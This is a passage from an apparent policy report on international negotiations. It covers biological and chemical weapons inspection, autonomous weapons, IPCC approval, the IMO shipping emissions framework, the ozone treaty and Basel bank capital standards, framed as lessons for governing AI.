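Zaidi and Dafoe identify a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that would make it harder to strengthen AI inspections later. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more weapons add little to its security, but they see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop adding to a country's power. A leading AI state might therefore have more to lose from stricter inspections than the nuclear powers did, and even the nuclear powers largely exempted themselves from inspection.

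## Biological, chemical and autonomous weapons: why inspection was refused or accepted

The bans on biological and chemical weapons apply to all their members, including the nuclear powers, so an inspectorate for either would have to visit American and Russian sites. Governments accepted such visits for chemical weapons in 1993. In 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a nearly complete draft of an inspection agreement for biological weapons.

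### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

In 1991 the United States blocked talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons because it thought no international body could do so. The Clinton administration shared this doubt but decided that a protocol could still deter cheating by making biological work more open. This account comes from *The BWC Protocol* by Ward (2004), who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001. Negotiations began in Geneva in 1995 under a consensus rule.

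The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a compromise text on 30 March 2001. It would have set up an organisation with about 250 staff, according to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*.

| Measure | How it would have worked | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Governments report their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and some other sites every year | Smaller defence facilities are exempt |
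| Random visits | Up to four inspectors visit a declared site after 14 days' notice | No more than seven a year in any country; drug production plants are exempt until at least the first review of the protocol |
| Clarification visits | If letters and a meeting leave doubts about a declaration, the organisation's 51-member council can impose a visit | Seven days' notice |
| Facility investigations | Up to 25 inspectors spend up to 84 hours at a suspect site | A majority of the council must approve |
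| Field investigations | Inspectors look into a suspected attack or an outbreak of disease | For an outbreak in another country, a majority of the council must approve |

Suppose one state suspected another of growing anthrax in a vaccine plant. It would need a majority on the council to send inspectors, and the accused government would then have up to 108 hours from notification to let them in. Ward writes that the equipment for a devastating attack could fit in a single room, so four and a half days might be long enough to clean it. The government could also refuse to let inspectors take samples.

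Supporters did not expect such an investigation to prove guilt. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the protocol was mainly meant to provide more information about sites that could serve both peaceful and military purposes, which would complicate cheating. A government that refused access would also attract suspicion.

### Why the United States rejected the protocol

Ambassador Donald Mahley announced the American decision in Geneva on 25 July 2001, in a speech published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He estimated that thousands or tens of thousands of places in the United States alone could make a biological weapon. He said governments would declare only some of these places, and inspectors would visit only some of those declared. Most visits would go to countries with large, legitimate biological industries, which he considered the least likely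 to cheat. His government had also studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information.

Mahley also feared for American secrets. The United States had described a larger biodefence programme than any other participant. If governments declared only part of this work, a cheat could hide weapons research in the rest, but declaring all of it would expose sensitive information. A production line's capacity can also reveal how much a company expects to sell. Mahley thought that a company that covered its equipment to protect such information might look guilty, and that denying an accusation afterwards would not undo the commercial damage.

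The American drug industry's trade association had raised similar concerns in 1998 about trade secrets, damage to companies' reputations and expensive new rules. It supported a protocol in principle and offered technical advice, but said it would not support a badly designed one. It wanted monitoring to start from a presumption of innocence.

Tóth's text largely met these concerns. It exempted drug production plants from random visits, let the host operate the inspectors' cameras, and allowed governments to close off sensitive areas. But each concession also reduced what inspectors could find. Mahley admitted that the text often reflected American wishes, but rejected it partly because inspections under it would detect so little.

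His claim that no amendment would help was consistent with his view that the whole method was unsuited to biology. This makes the American position a principled disagreement under the definitions used earlier, although the consensus rule turned it into obstruction. Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called the American position a "double rejection" because Washington refused both the draft and further efforts to negotiate such an agreement.

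At least one American expert disagreed that a weak protocol was worse than none. James Leonard, a former ambassador, accepted that the protocol had clear imperfections but thought that completing it would make the United States safer. He had testified to Congress two weeks earlier at the same hearing as Mahley, according to the State Department's record of Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

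### Other governments' demands

Ward argues that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection, because other governments were trying to weaken the text. Russia wanted the protocol to define key terms in the 1972 treaty and set how much of each germ a laboratory could hold without suspicion. Clear definitions help a treaty with penalties, but a laboratory could have stayed below the limit until it was ready to make a weapon, because a small culture grows into a large one within days.

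Russia also proposed at first that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, could authorise an investigation of a suspected violation. It later wanted to bar evidence from defectors, and it opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. In 1979 anthrax had broken out near a secret Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that there had been offensive work there, yet Russia's delegation still told the negotiators that tainted meat had caused the outbreak. Without outbreak investigations, inspectors could not have examined a case like Sverdlovsk, so Russia's request meets the test for dilution.

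China, India, Iran and Pakistan led a campaign against Western export controls. The 1972 treaty promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and many developing countries thought suppliers were breaking this promise by each deciding which countries to trust. The four governments wanted common rules, a panel that could overturn a refusal to export, and an end to the Australia Group, in which supplier countries coordinate their controls. Ward suspects that Iran wanted equipment for a weapons programme, but the four governments' complaint about unequal treatment resembles the one India had made about nuclear inspections in the 1950s. Pakistan also asked for a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds.

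Brazil, Chile and South Africa welcomed Tóth's text, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported the text as the basis for a decision. These statements came on 23 and 24 July, immediately before Mahley spoke.

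The two accounts can be reconciled, because a government can accept a text as the basis for a decision and still demand changes before agreeing to it. Under a consensus rule, a few holdouts would have been enough to block agreement. In early May, China, Iran and Pakistan had joined a call for the group to return to the older draft, which still contained all the unresolved disputes. But the later statements suggest that some of these governments may have been willing to settle. Because the United States rejected the text first, none of them had to reveal whether it would have compromised.

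### Why chemical manufacturers helped to design inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks that they do and regularly visits civilian plants that handle the most relevant chemicals. *Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a review by an OPCW official (Manley, 2002), reports that the OPCW carried out more than 1,200 inspections in over 50 countries in its first five years.

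Chemical manufacturers took part well before governments had agreed on the treaty text. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, industry representatives from around the world backed a ban that included the destruction of all stockpiles and weapons plants. A spokesman for the American manufacturers' association, which represented 175 companies, said the representatives' statement meant that makers of civilian chemicals supported an early treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. The Indian defence institute IDSA (2012) considers the industry's support critical to many countries' ratification.

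Companies and governments also ran trial inspections in working plants. Canada held one of its trials in 1990 at a Merck Frosst drug factory in Quebec, where inspectors examined how the factory used a chemical covered by the draft treaty and how their visit would affect confidential business information. The drug industry therefore had some experience with arms inspectors when the biological talks began five years later.

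The industry had several reasons to cooperate. In the 1960s American chemical companies lobbied against the 1925 ban on using poison gas. Scandals followed over Agent Orange, the toxic herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and the deadly gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal in 1984. On one reading, companies accepted costly inspections to repair their reputation. By 1990 an American producer was refusing to sell the army an ingredient for nerve gas. Companies that helped write the rules could also make them less disruptive.

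Once the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, American chemical manufacturers also had a financial reason to support it. Members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and those restrictions were due to tighten three years after it took effect. When opponents in the US Senate tried to prevent ratification, the manufacturers warned that staying out would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, days before it took effect.

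### How managed access protects secrets

Inspectors make routine visits, but any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects in another member state. The site does not have to be a declared facility, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California. An inspector looking for nerve gas might therefore have to enter a building that contains nuclear weapons.

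Managed access procedures let inspectors into sensitive sites without showing them everything. A defence minister told Parliament in November 1990 that Britain had tested the idea in six practice inspections at government sites over two years (Hansard, 1990). Graham Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, described the results in *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990).

In the early exercises, the hosts argued over access at every door. Inspectors who argued their way into a building and found it empty became more suspicious and demanded to see more. The British therefore tried letting inspectors choose which parts of a site to see. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, inspectors could pick any 20 per cent of the bunkers. While they waited outside, staff covered the sensitive features of the weapons, and others checked that nobody carried anything out. At a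 site that designed and made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about forty zones and let inspectors choose a fifth of them. The hosts covered sensitive equipment only if it was too small to contain anything relevant to the chemical treaty.

Cooper thought that letting inspectors choose zones freely practically ruled out keeping chemical weapons in any of them. If inspectors choose eight of forty zones at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding weapons kept in one zone and about a 69 per cent chance of finding weapons spread across five. Random choice is therefore much more likely to find a large chemical stockpile than a small biological laboratory.

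Preparing for inspection matters as much as the rules. Cooper advised each site to decide in advance what it needed to hide and to begin by offering modest access that it could extend. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) similarly concluded in 1993 that companies could reduce their concerns about inspection by preparing for it.

Congress nevertheless narrowed the inspectors' rights when it wrote the treaty into American law in 1998. The law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and prohibits inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. The treaty gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Managed access already protected military secrets, so the president did not need the power to refuse inspections for that purpose, and other governments could claim the same exception. The power has had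 little effect on challenge inspections, because no member requested one in the treaty's first quarter-century. The practice runs are therefore still the best evidence of how well managed access would work at a site whose owner does not want inspectors there.

### What made the difference

Mahley's explanation was technical. For economic reasons, only a limited number of plants produce the main ingredients for chemical weapons, and these plants need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. If inspectors find such a plant that was not declared, that alone is suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work.

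This difference doesn't fully explain why inspection was refused, since the Clinton administration held much the same view of biological verification and negotiated anyway. The Bush administration drew a different conclusion from similar evidence. Governments disagreed about whether a treaty that could not reliably catch cheats was still useful, and better detection technology would only partly have resolved that disagreement.

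The chemical and biological talks also differed in leadership. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and their officials met regularly while the wider treaty was being negotiated. In Ward's account of the biological talks, American officials were split between those who wanted to copy the chemical treaty and those who wanted something much smaller. Western governments also disagreed with one another, so they never jointly opposed Russian and Iranian demands. Pearson and colleagues' count suggests that many governments were nonetheless ready to decide, which would make Washington more responsible than Ward's account implies.

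Industry's influence is the hardest to measure. Chemical manufacturers helped design an inspectorate, while drug companies mostly tried to limit one. But the United States had already blocked biological talks in 1991, seven years before the drug industry set out its conditions, so the industry may have reinforced the later American refusal without being its main cause. Trade penalties gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join the treaty, whereas Tóth's text mainly offered members benefits such as scientific cooperation and help against an attack. Because the two treaties differ on all these points, comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive.

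### The biological talks after 2001

At the treaty's review conference in December 2001, the United States also asked to end the negotiating group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year, and members then settled for regular meetings on subjects such as national laws and laboratory security. They did not return to compliance and verification in a formal negotiating setting until December 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the convention. That group also needs consensus, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

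In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how the system would work. His administration made this proposal while opposing international control of AI.

AI could help with the problem Mahley described, that there are too many laboratories to inspect. A program could compare governments' declarations with scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and pick out a few sites from tens of thousands. It would be less useful for judging intent. If it flagged a laboratory for buying a large fermenter, somebody would still have to find out whether the fermenter was for vaccine or anthrax, and that could require the kind of visit the United States refused in 2001. Governments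 would also have to agree on which data they must supply and who runs the program, since a country that distrusts American inspectors has little reason to trust an American model to choose the sites they visit.

### Autonomous weapons and the limits of consensus

Talks on autonomous weapons have not yet reached the question of inspectors, because governments still disagree about whether to have binding rules at all. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack a target without further human approval. Only some of them use AI (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

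Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 members and decides by consensus. In December 2021, supporters of a ban failed to get a mandate to negotiate one, against opposition from Russia, the United States and other countries, according to *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (News, 2021). Reuters reported that India and other countries doubted the need for a treaty.

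Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that international humanitarian law already applies to them. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. In 2021 the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead of a treaty. Supporters of new rules answer that existing law assumes someone can foresee what an attack will do. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when. States that develop autonomous weapons also have a military reason to object, since they want more freedom to develop them.

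A group of government experts then received the narrower task of formulating, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* (2026). This wording let governments work on the instrument's content while putting off the dispute over whether it would bind them. By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group adopted its report on 4 September, a UN transcript records.

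Before the review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Diplomats told InfoCom that some formal sessions had been cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure. The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November, following hours of argument over a few words.

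Members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The experts can recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, but the conference did not commit anyone to adopting one (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*).

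The decision goes further than the one in 2021, which set no concrete goal. But in 2028 any one of the objectors can again refuse to make the instrument binding. Compliance with a binding text would be at least as hard to verify as compliance with a ban on biological weapons. The same drone might wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and public information often does not reveal how much a human was involved in a particular strike.

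Supporters can still turn to the General Assembly. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Red Cross. Only about 100 had wanted binding rules soon, so some of the 163 may prefer a voluntary text. But the Assembly can start treaty talks by majority vote. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, the Assembly adopted the same treaty by vote within days. A group of willing states could also negotiate outside the UN, as others did to ban landmines and cluster munitions.

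The Assembly has not yet opened such talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban would do little if it covered only countries that do not make the weapons. Campaigners reply that the landmine ban made landmines unacceptable almost everywhere, although several major powers never joined it. But landmines were an old weapon of declining military value, while armies are still discovering what autonomous weapons can do. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would therefore probably take longer to influence the states that matter most than the landmine ban did.

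## Climate, shipping and ozone: delay, threats and a change of side

Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) by consensus, as they do texts on autonomous weapons, yet the panel has kept publishing since 1990. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, opponents delayed an emissions plan by majority vote after the United States threatened the plan's supporters. By contrast, the 1987 ozone treaty moved forward because the companies that made the harmful chemicals stopped opposing limits, and they eventually accepted a ban.

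### How governments edit the IPCC's summaries

Scientists write the chapters of an IPCC report, which can run to thousands of pages. Governments accept the chapters as a whole without editing them, but they do edit the Summary for Policymakers, a much shorter document that most officials and journalists read instead.

The authors send governments a draft and receive written comments, and then delegates meet for about a week. A sentence appears on a screen, and any delegation can object or propose other words. The authors are in the room and say whether the new words still match the chapter. If delegates can't agree, a smaller group works on the passage and brings it back. Under the rules, a government can record its dissent and let a passage through, but delegates usually keep negotiating until nobody objects. If someone still objects, they may drop the passage.

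Some of the best-documented deletions date from April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve an IPCC summary on ways to cut emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation. His open letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014), says that delegates approved the section on cooperation only after removing almost three-quarters of its text, including nearly all the examples. Sometimes one or two countries could get a sentence removed. Many delegates also negotiated climate treaties for their governments and did not want the IPCC to publish anything that could weaken their position. At the same meeting, delegates deleted graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, because such groups could affect who had to pay for emissions cuts.

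The chapters kept this material, so readers willing to look could still find it. Most of the cuts were to material about which countries should act. Governments have approved strong statements about the climate itself, including the 2021 finding that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet.

The IPCC loses text to get its summaries approved, but approval by both oil exporters and small island states makes it harder for either to dismiss the findings later. Governments can still approve a summary and distance themselves from the findings. When governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, the United States said that its acceptance did not mean it endorsed the findings. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would only "note" it. The UN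 panel on AI avoids such cuts, but its reports lack governments' approval.

### The shipping framework and the American threats

International shipping produces nearly 3 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members unanimously set a goal of net zero by or around 2050, meaning that ships would emit no more greenhouse gas than was removed from the atmosphere. The Net-Zero Framework was supposed to turn that goal into binding rules.

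The framework would have required ships to cut the emissions per unit of fuel energy between 2028 and 2035. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two sets of limits, one stricter than the other. A ship that missed them would buy "remedial units", priced by how far it fell short. The money would go into a fund to reward clean ships and help developing countries. Island states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions, so they already regarded the framework as a compromise.

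The IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. The supporters included all 27 EU countries, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, India, Japan and South Korea, and the opponents were oil producers, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. The committee still had to adopt the rules formally at a special session in October.

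In August four members of President Trump's cabinet, including Rubio and Lutnick, announced in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* that the United States would fight the framework. They called it "a global carbon tax on Americans levied by an unaccountable UN organization". They argued that it would raise prices, require fuels that were not available on a global scale, benefit China, and rule out liquefied natural gas and biofuels, in which American companies lead. They warned other IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if it lost.

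The threats became more specific as the session approached. On 10 October the administration said it was considering visa restrictions and other measures against countries that supported the framework (Mcarthur, *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, 2025). American officials also threatened tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025).

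### The arguments about cost and authority

Evidence supports the cost argument. In October 2026 sustainable methanol delivered in Singapore cost $48.47 per gigajoule, compared with $22.78 for conventional fuel oil, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). Low-carbon fuels made up less than 1 per cent of the fuel ships used. Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states warned in a submitted analysis that the framework would increase commodity prices, according to King & Spalding's *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping* (2025).

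Supporters could answer that clean fuels are scarce partly because no rule gives shipowners a reason to pay more for them. The claim about LNG and biofuels was also exaggerated. *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the framework would not have banned either, although ships running only on LNG would eventually have had to pay.

The argument about authority is that a UN agency should not collect what amounts to a tax. The IMO's member governments would have created the fee by amending a treaty, so the agency would not have imposed it by itself. But countries that accept a shipping rule generally apply it to every ship that enters their ports, so American ships could have had to pay abroad even if the United States had rejected the amendment.

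By November 2026 several delegations were making the narrower legal argument that mandatory payments fall outside the part of the pollution treaty that the IMO wanted to amend, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). This objection would apply even to a cheap scheme. But it does not justify threatening other countries with tariffs, because governments could have settled it through legal advice or by choosing a different treaty.

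### The October 2025 vote

The special session lasted from 14 to 17 October. The United States and Saudi Arabia proposed changing how the rules would take effect, according to Riviera Maritime Media's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. IMO amendments normally take effect unless enough states object. Under the "explicit" procedure the two governments wanted, the rules would have taken effect only after enough states formally accepted them, so governments could have delayed them by doing nothing.

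On the last day, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year so that members could "take a pause and choose unity". The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, by the campaign group Seas At Risk, reports that Brazil had wanted a vote on adoption but the procedural motion came first. Opponents could win a delay more easily than supporters could win adoption, because adjournment needed only a simple majority, while adoption would have needed two-thirds of the treaty members voting.

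China, India and Panama had supported the framework in April but voted for the delay, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). Japan and South Korea, which had also voted for it in April, abstained. Greece and Cyprus, both major shipowning countries, also abstained, breaking with most of the EU.

Researchers at University College London (UCL) who followed the talks first treated these changes as evidence that the American threats had worked (India Shipping News, *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*). A week later they were more cautious, still calling American and Saudi pressure central but finding the full explanation "difficult to decompose" (India Shipping News, *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*). Some delegates told Argus that "outside pressures" mattered more than concerns about the text (*IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG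 pricing*, 2025).

Pressure probably affected some votes, but not every country that voted to adjourn opposed the framework. The Maritime Executive suggests that supporters might have preferred a delay to a likely defeat. That could explain the vote of China, which openly favoured adoption beforehand and was again among the framework's supporters in December 2026. It is less convincing for Panama, which later helped to propose a weaker plan.

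### What happened when the year ended

In February 2026, during the year's delay, the Trump administration drafted a diplomatic message urging governments to "end consideration" of the framework before discussing anything else. According to Schonhardt, the administration also opposed any replacement with a carbon tax, a financial penalty or a multilateral fund. Liberia, Argentina and Panama proposed a version with no direct carbon fee and with targets that would depend on how much clean fuel the market was using.

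Liberia and Panama have one vote each at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), but they have extra influence because they register a large part of the world's merchant fleet. States that together hold more than half of registered tonnage can overturn an IMO decision by objecting in writing, so the main registries could still stop rules adopted by a narrow majority of countries.

| Date | Question | Outcome |
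|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Approve the draft framework | 63 for, 16 against |
| October 2025 | Adjourn the adoption session for a year | 57 for, 49 against, 21 abstentions |
| May 2026 | Keep the framework as the basis for talks | No vote; 55 states spoke for it and 51 for reopening or weakening it |
| December 2026 | Resume the adoption session | No vote on adoption; talks continue on a weaker text |

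The May figures come from Schandert (2026), *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*. UCL counted 59 supporters in *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*. Five countries that had voted for the delay returned to the framework, ten that had abstained or taken no position now supported it, and two moved the other way. Seven countries supported Japan's proposal to remove the carbon price, and 24 supported a proposal led by Argentina to remove both the price and the fund.

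These gains did not produce a decision. A working group in November ended without an agreed text, although most states that spoke still supported the April 2025 design. The IMO had reserved 4 December for the resumed adoption session, but its environment committee used the day for its own meeting. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, had said he wanted to avoid another divisive vote.

The committee then approved a different text as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief reports three main changes from the framework:

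- One set of limits would replace the two at first and split into two later. The text gives neither the new targets nor the date of the split.
- A company whose ship missed its target could invest in cleaner shipping and earn a return on the investment, instead of paying into the fund.
- The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, so ships would have to comply by 2030.

A group that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the investment option. It would reduce the role of a UN fund that the United States objects to, but it could let a company profit after missing its target. Governments could have addressed that objection by asking companies to pay for projects directly, without earning a return. A delegate told Carbon Brief that companies would choose profitable projects and that small islands would be the last to benefit.

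The October 2025 vote was obstruction under the definitions used here, since it kept the new fund from being set up. The December text may turn out to be dilution, but nobody can judge whether the rules would still work until governments fill in the targets. Governments are due to consider the text in April 2027 and could adopt it that October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. Tonga fears that the remaining disputes cannot be resolved, and Tuvalu has threatened to go to the International Court of Justice. The original framework could technically still be adopted, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026).

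### Why CFC producers changed sides

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from harmful ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the theory but promised to stop production if reliable evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. When its environmental regulator proposed wider limits in 1980, producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist them.

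In September 1986 the Alliance said it would support international limits, and DuPont soon did too. Three developments had made limits more attractive to them.

DuPont knew of possible substitutes, but it had cut back its research on them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. They would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them until regulation limited CFCs.

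The producers also expected new American rules with or without a treaty. An environmental group had sued the regulator, which then had to decide by a fixed date whether to regulate further. Members of Congress were preparing their own bills.

Rules in the United States alone would have put American producers at a disadvantage. They had already lost most of the American spray-can market, while European companies such as Britain's ICI had kept their own. A treaty would also restrict their competitors.

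DuPont at first supported limits on CFCs but not a ban. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a large scientific review reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

Historians disagree about how much each cause mattered. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), emphasise that DuPont could expect to profit from substitutes under strict rules. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives more credit in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) to science, public concern and diplomacy, and stresses that replacements were not ready when governments signed. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives a large role to the expert panels that advised governments after 1987. The panels, which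 had many members from industry, repeatedly found that users could give up CFCs faster than expected.

The timing fits a combination of these explanations. Commercial interests help explain why DuPont accepted limits before the science was settled. They are a weaker explanation for the company's sudden decision in March 1988, because its commercial position had hardly changed that month.

### Trade limits and later tightening

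Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply.

Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Later restrictions covered exports of CFCs to those countries and imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to keep making cheap refrigerators would therefore lose foreign supplies of CFCs and many of its customers. Producers also had less reason to move their factories to non-members. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it followed the treaty's rules. The chemical weapons treaty later restricted trade with non-members too.

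In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett considers the trade limits essential to the treaty's success. China and India stayed out of the treaty until members agreed in London in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries switch. The American government at first resisted the fund but accepted it shortly before the meeting.

In London members also agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries to 1996. They could tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote with enough support from both industrial and developing countries, and the new limits bound every member. Adding a new chemical required an amendment that each country had to ratify. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to add hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes for CFCs that do not damage ozone but warm the climate.

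### What separates shipping from ozone

Much of the shipping industry wants global rules for the same reason DuPont did. Schuler reports that 107 shipping organisations asked governments for a workable global framework before the December 2026 meeting. German shipowners, who already face stricter rules in Europe than many competitors do elsewhere, supported the framework, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*. Fear of uneven rules is therefore not enough by itself to secure an agreement.

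Shipping companies buy the fuel that causes the harm, whereas DuPont sold CFCs. CFCs brought in only a small part of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to make the chemicals that could replace them. Saudi Arabia depends heavily on oil and has no assurance that it would supply the methanol or ammonia that replaced oil-based fuel. A subsidy for clean fuel could help shipowners without giving oil exporters a reason to change sides.

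The United States also played opposite roles in the two negotiations. In the 1980s it had already restricted CFCs at home and wanted other countries to follow, but in 2025 it rejected a price on shipping emissions at home and abroad. Countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty risked losing trade, whereas before the shipping vote the United States threatened countries that supported the price with tariffs, visa limits and port charges.

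## Banking, accounting and tax: agreements that keep national differences

Under the ozone treaty, a two-thirds vote could tighten the limits for every member. Governments have kept more control over bank capital, company accounts and corporate tax. They agreed to make their rules in these fields somewhat more alike, but kept ways to depart from the common rules. The United States helped to start all three efforts and later limited its own part in each.

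### What the Basel Committee can require

A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money. If a bank backs a $100 loan with $8 of capital, it can lose $8 before its depositors and other creditors are at risk. Bankers regard capital as an expensive way to fund loans, so a country that raises its capital requirements alone may put its own banks at a disadvantage.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes common minimum standards. Its *Charter* states that the committee's decisions have no legal force. Members decide by consensus and commit to putting the standards into their own law by an agreed date. They also agree to reviews of how closely their laws match. They may exceed the minimum, and where they cannot copy a standard exactly, they should find the closest equivalent.

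The Committee can criticise a member but cannot fine or suspend it. In 2014 its reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant". One reason was that the EU had exempted banks' derivatives contracts with many companies from one of the capital charges, an exemption it kept after the review.

### Why the United States and Britain wanted the 1988 accord

After the Latin American debt crisis began in 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that Japanese competitors had much less and could therefore lend more cheaply, so in 1983 Congress told regulators to seek similar standards abroad. The Bank of England had the same worry about competition in London. In January 1987 the United States and Britain published a joint proposal, which they could have applied to any foreign bank that wanted to operate in New York or London. Japanese banks needed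 both markets, and Japan joined the talks. The Basel Committee agreed on an accord in July 1988.

The accord required banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, adjusted for risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full and needed $8 of capital. A $100 mortgage counted as half and needed $4, and a loan to the government of a wealthy country could need none. Japan won the right for banks to count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. When Tokyo share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, much of this capital disappeared just as the banks' loans were going bad.

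Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians wanted the accord to shift costs onto Japanese banks. Ethan Kapstein's *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989) gives more weight to regulators' growing agreement on how to measure risk. The Japanese concession suggests that the two dominant financial centres could get other countries to negotiate but could not dictate every term.

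### The last part of Basel III

The Committee tightened its standards after the 2007–09 financial crisis and agreed on the last part of this reform, often called the Basel III endgame, in December 2017. Among other things, the endgame limits how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own estimates of risk. Members were supposed to apply it from 2022, but the Committee moved the deadline to 2023 because of the pandemic.

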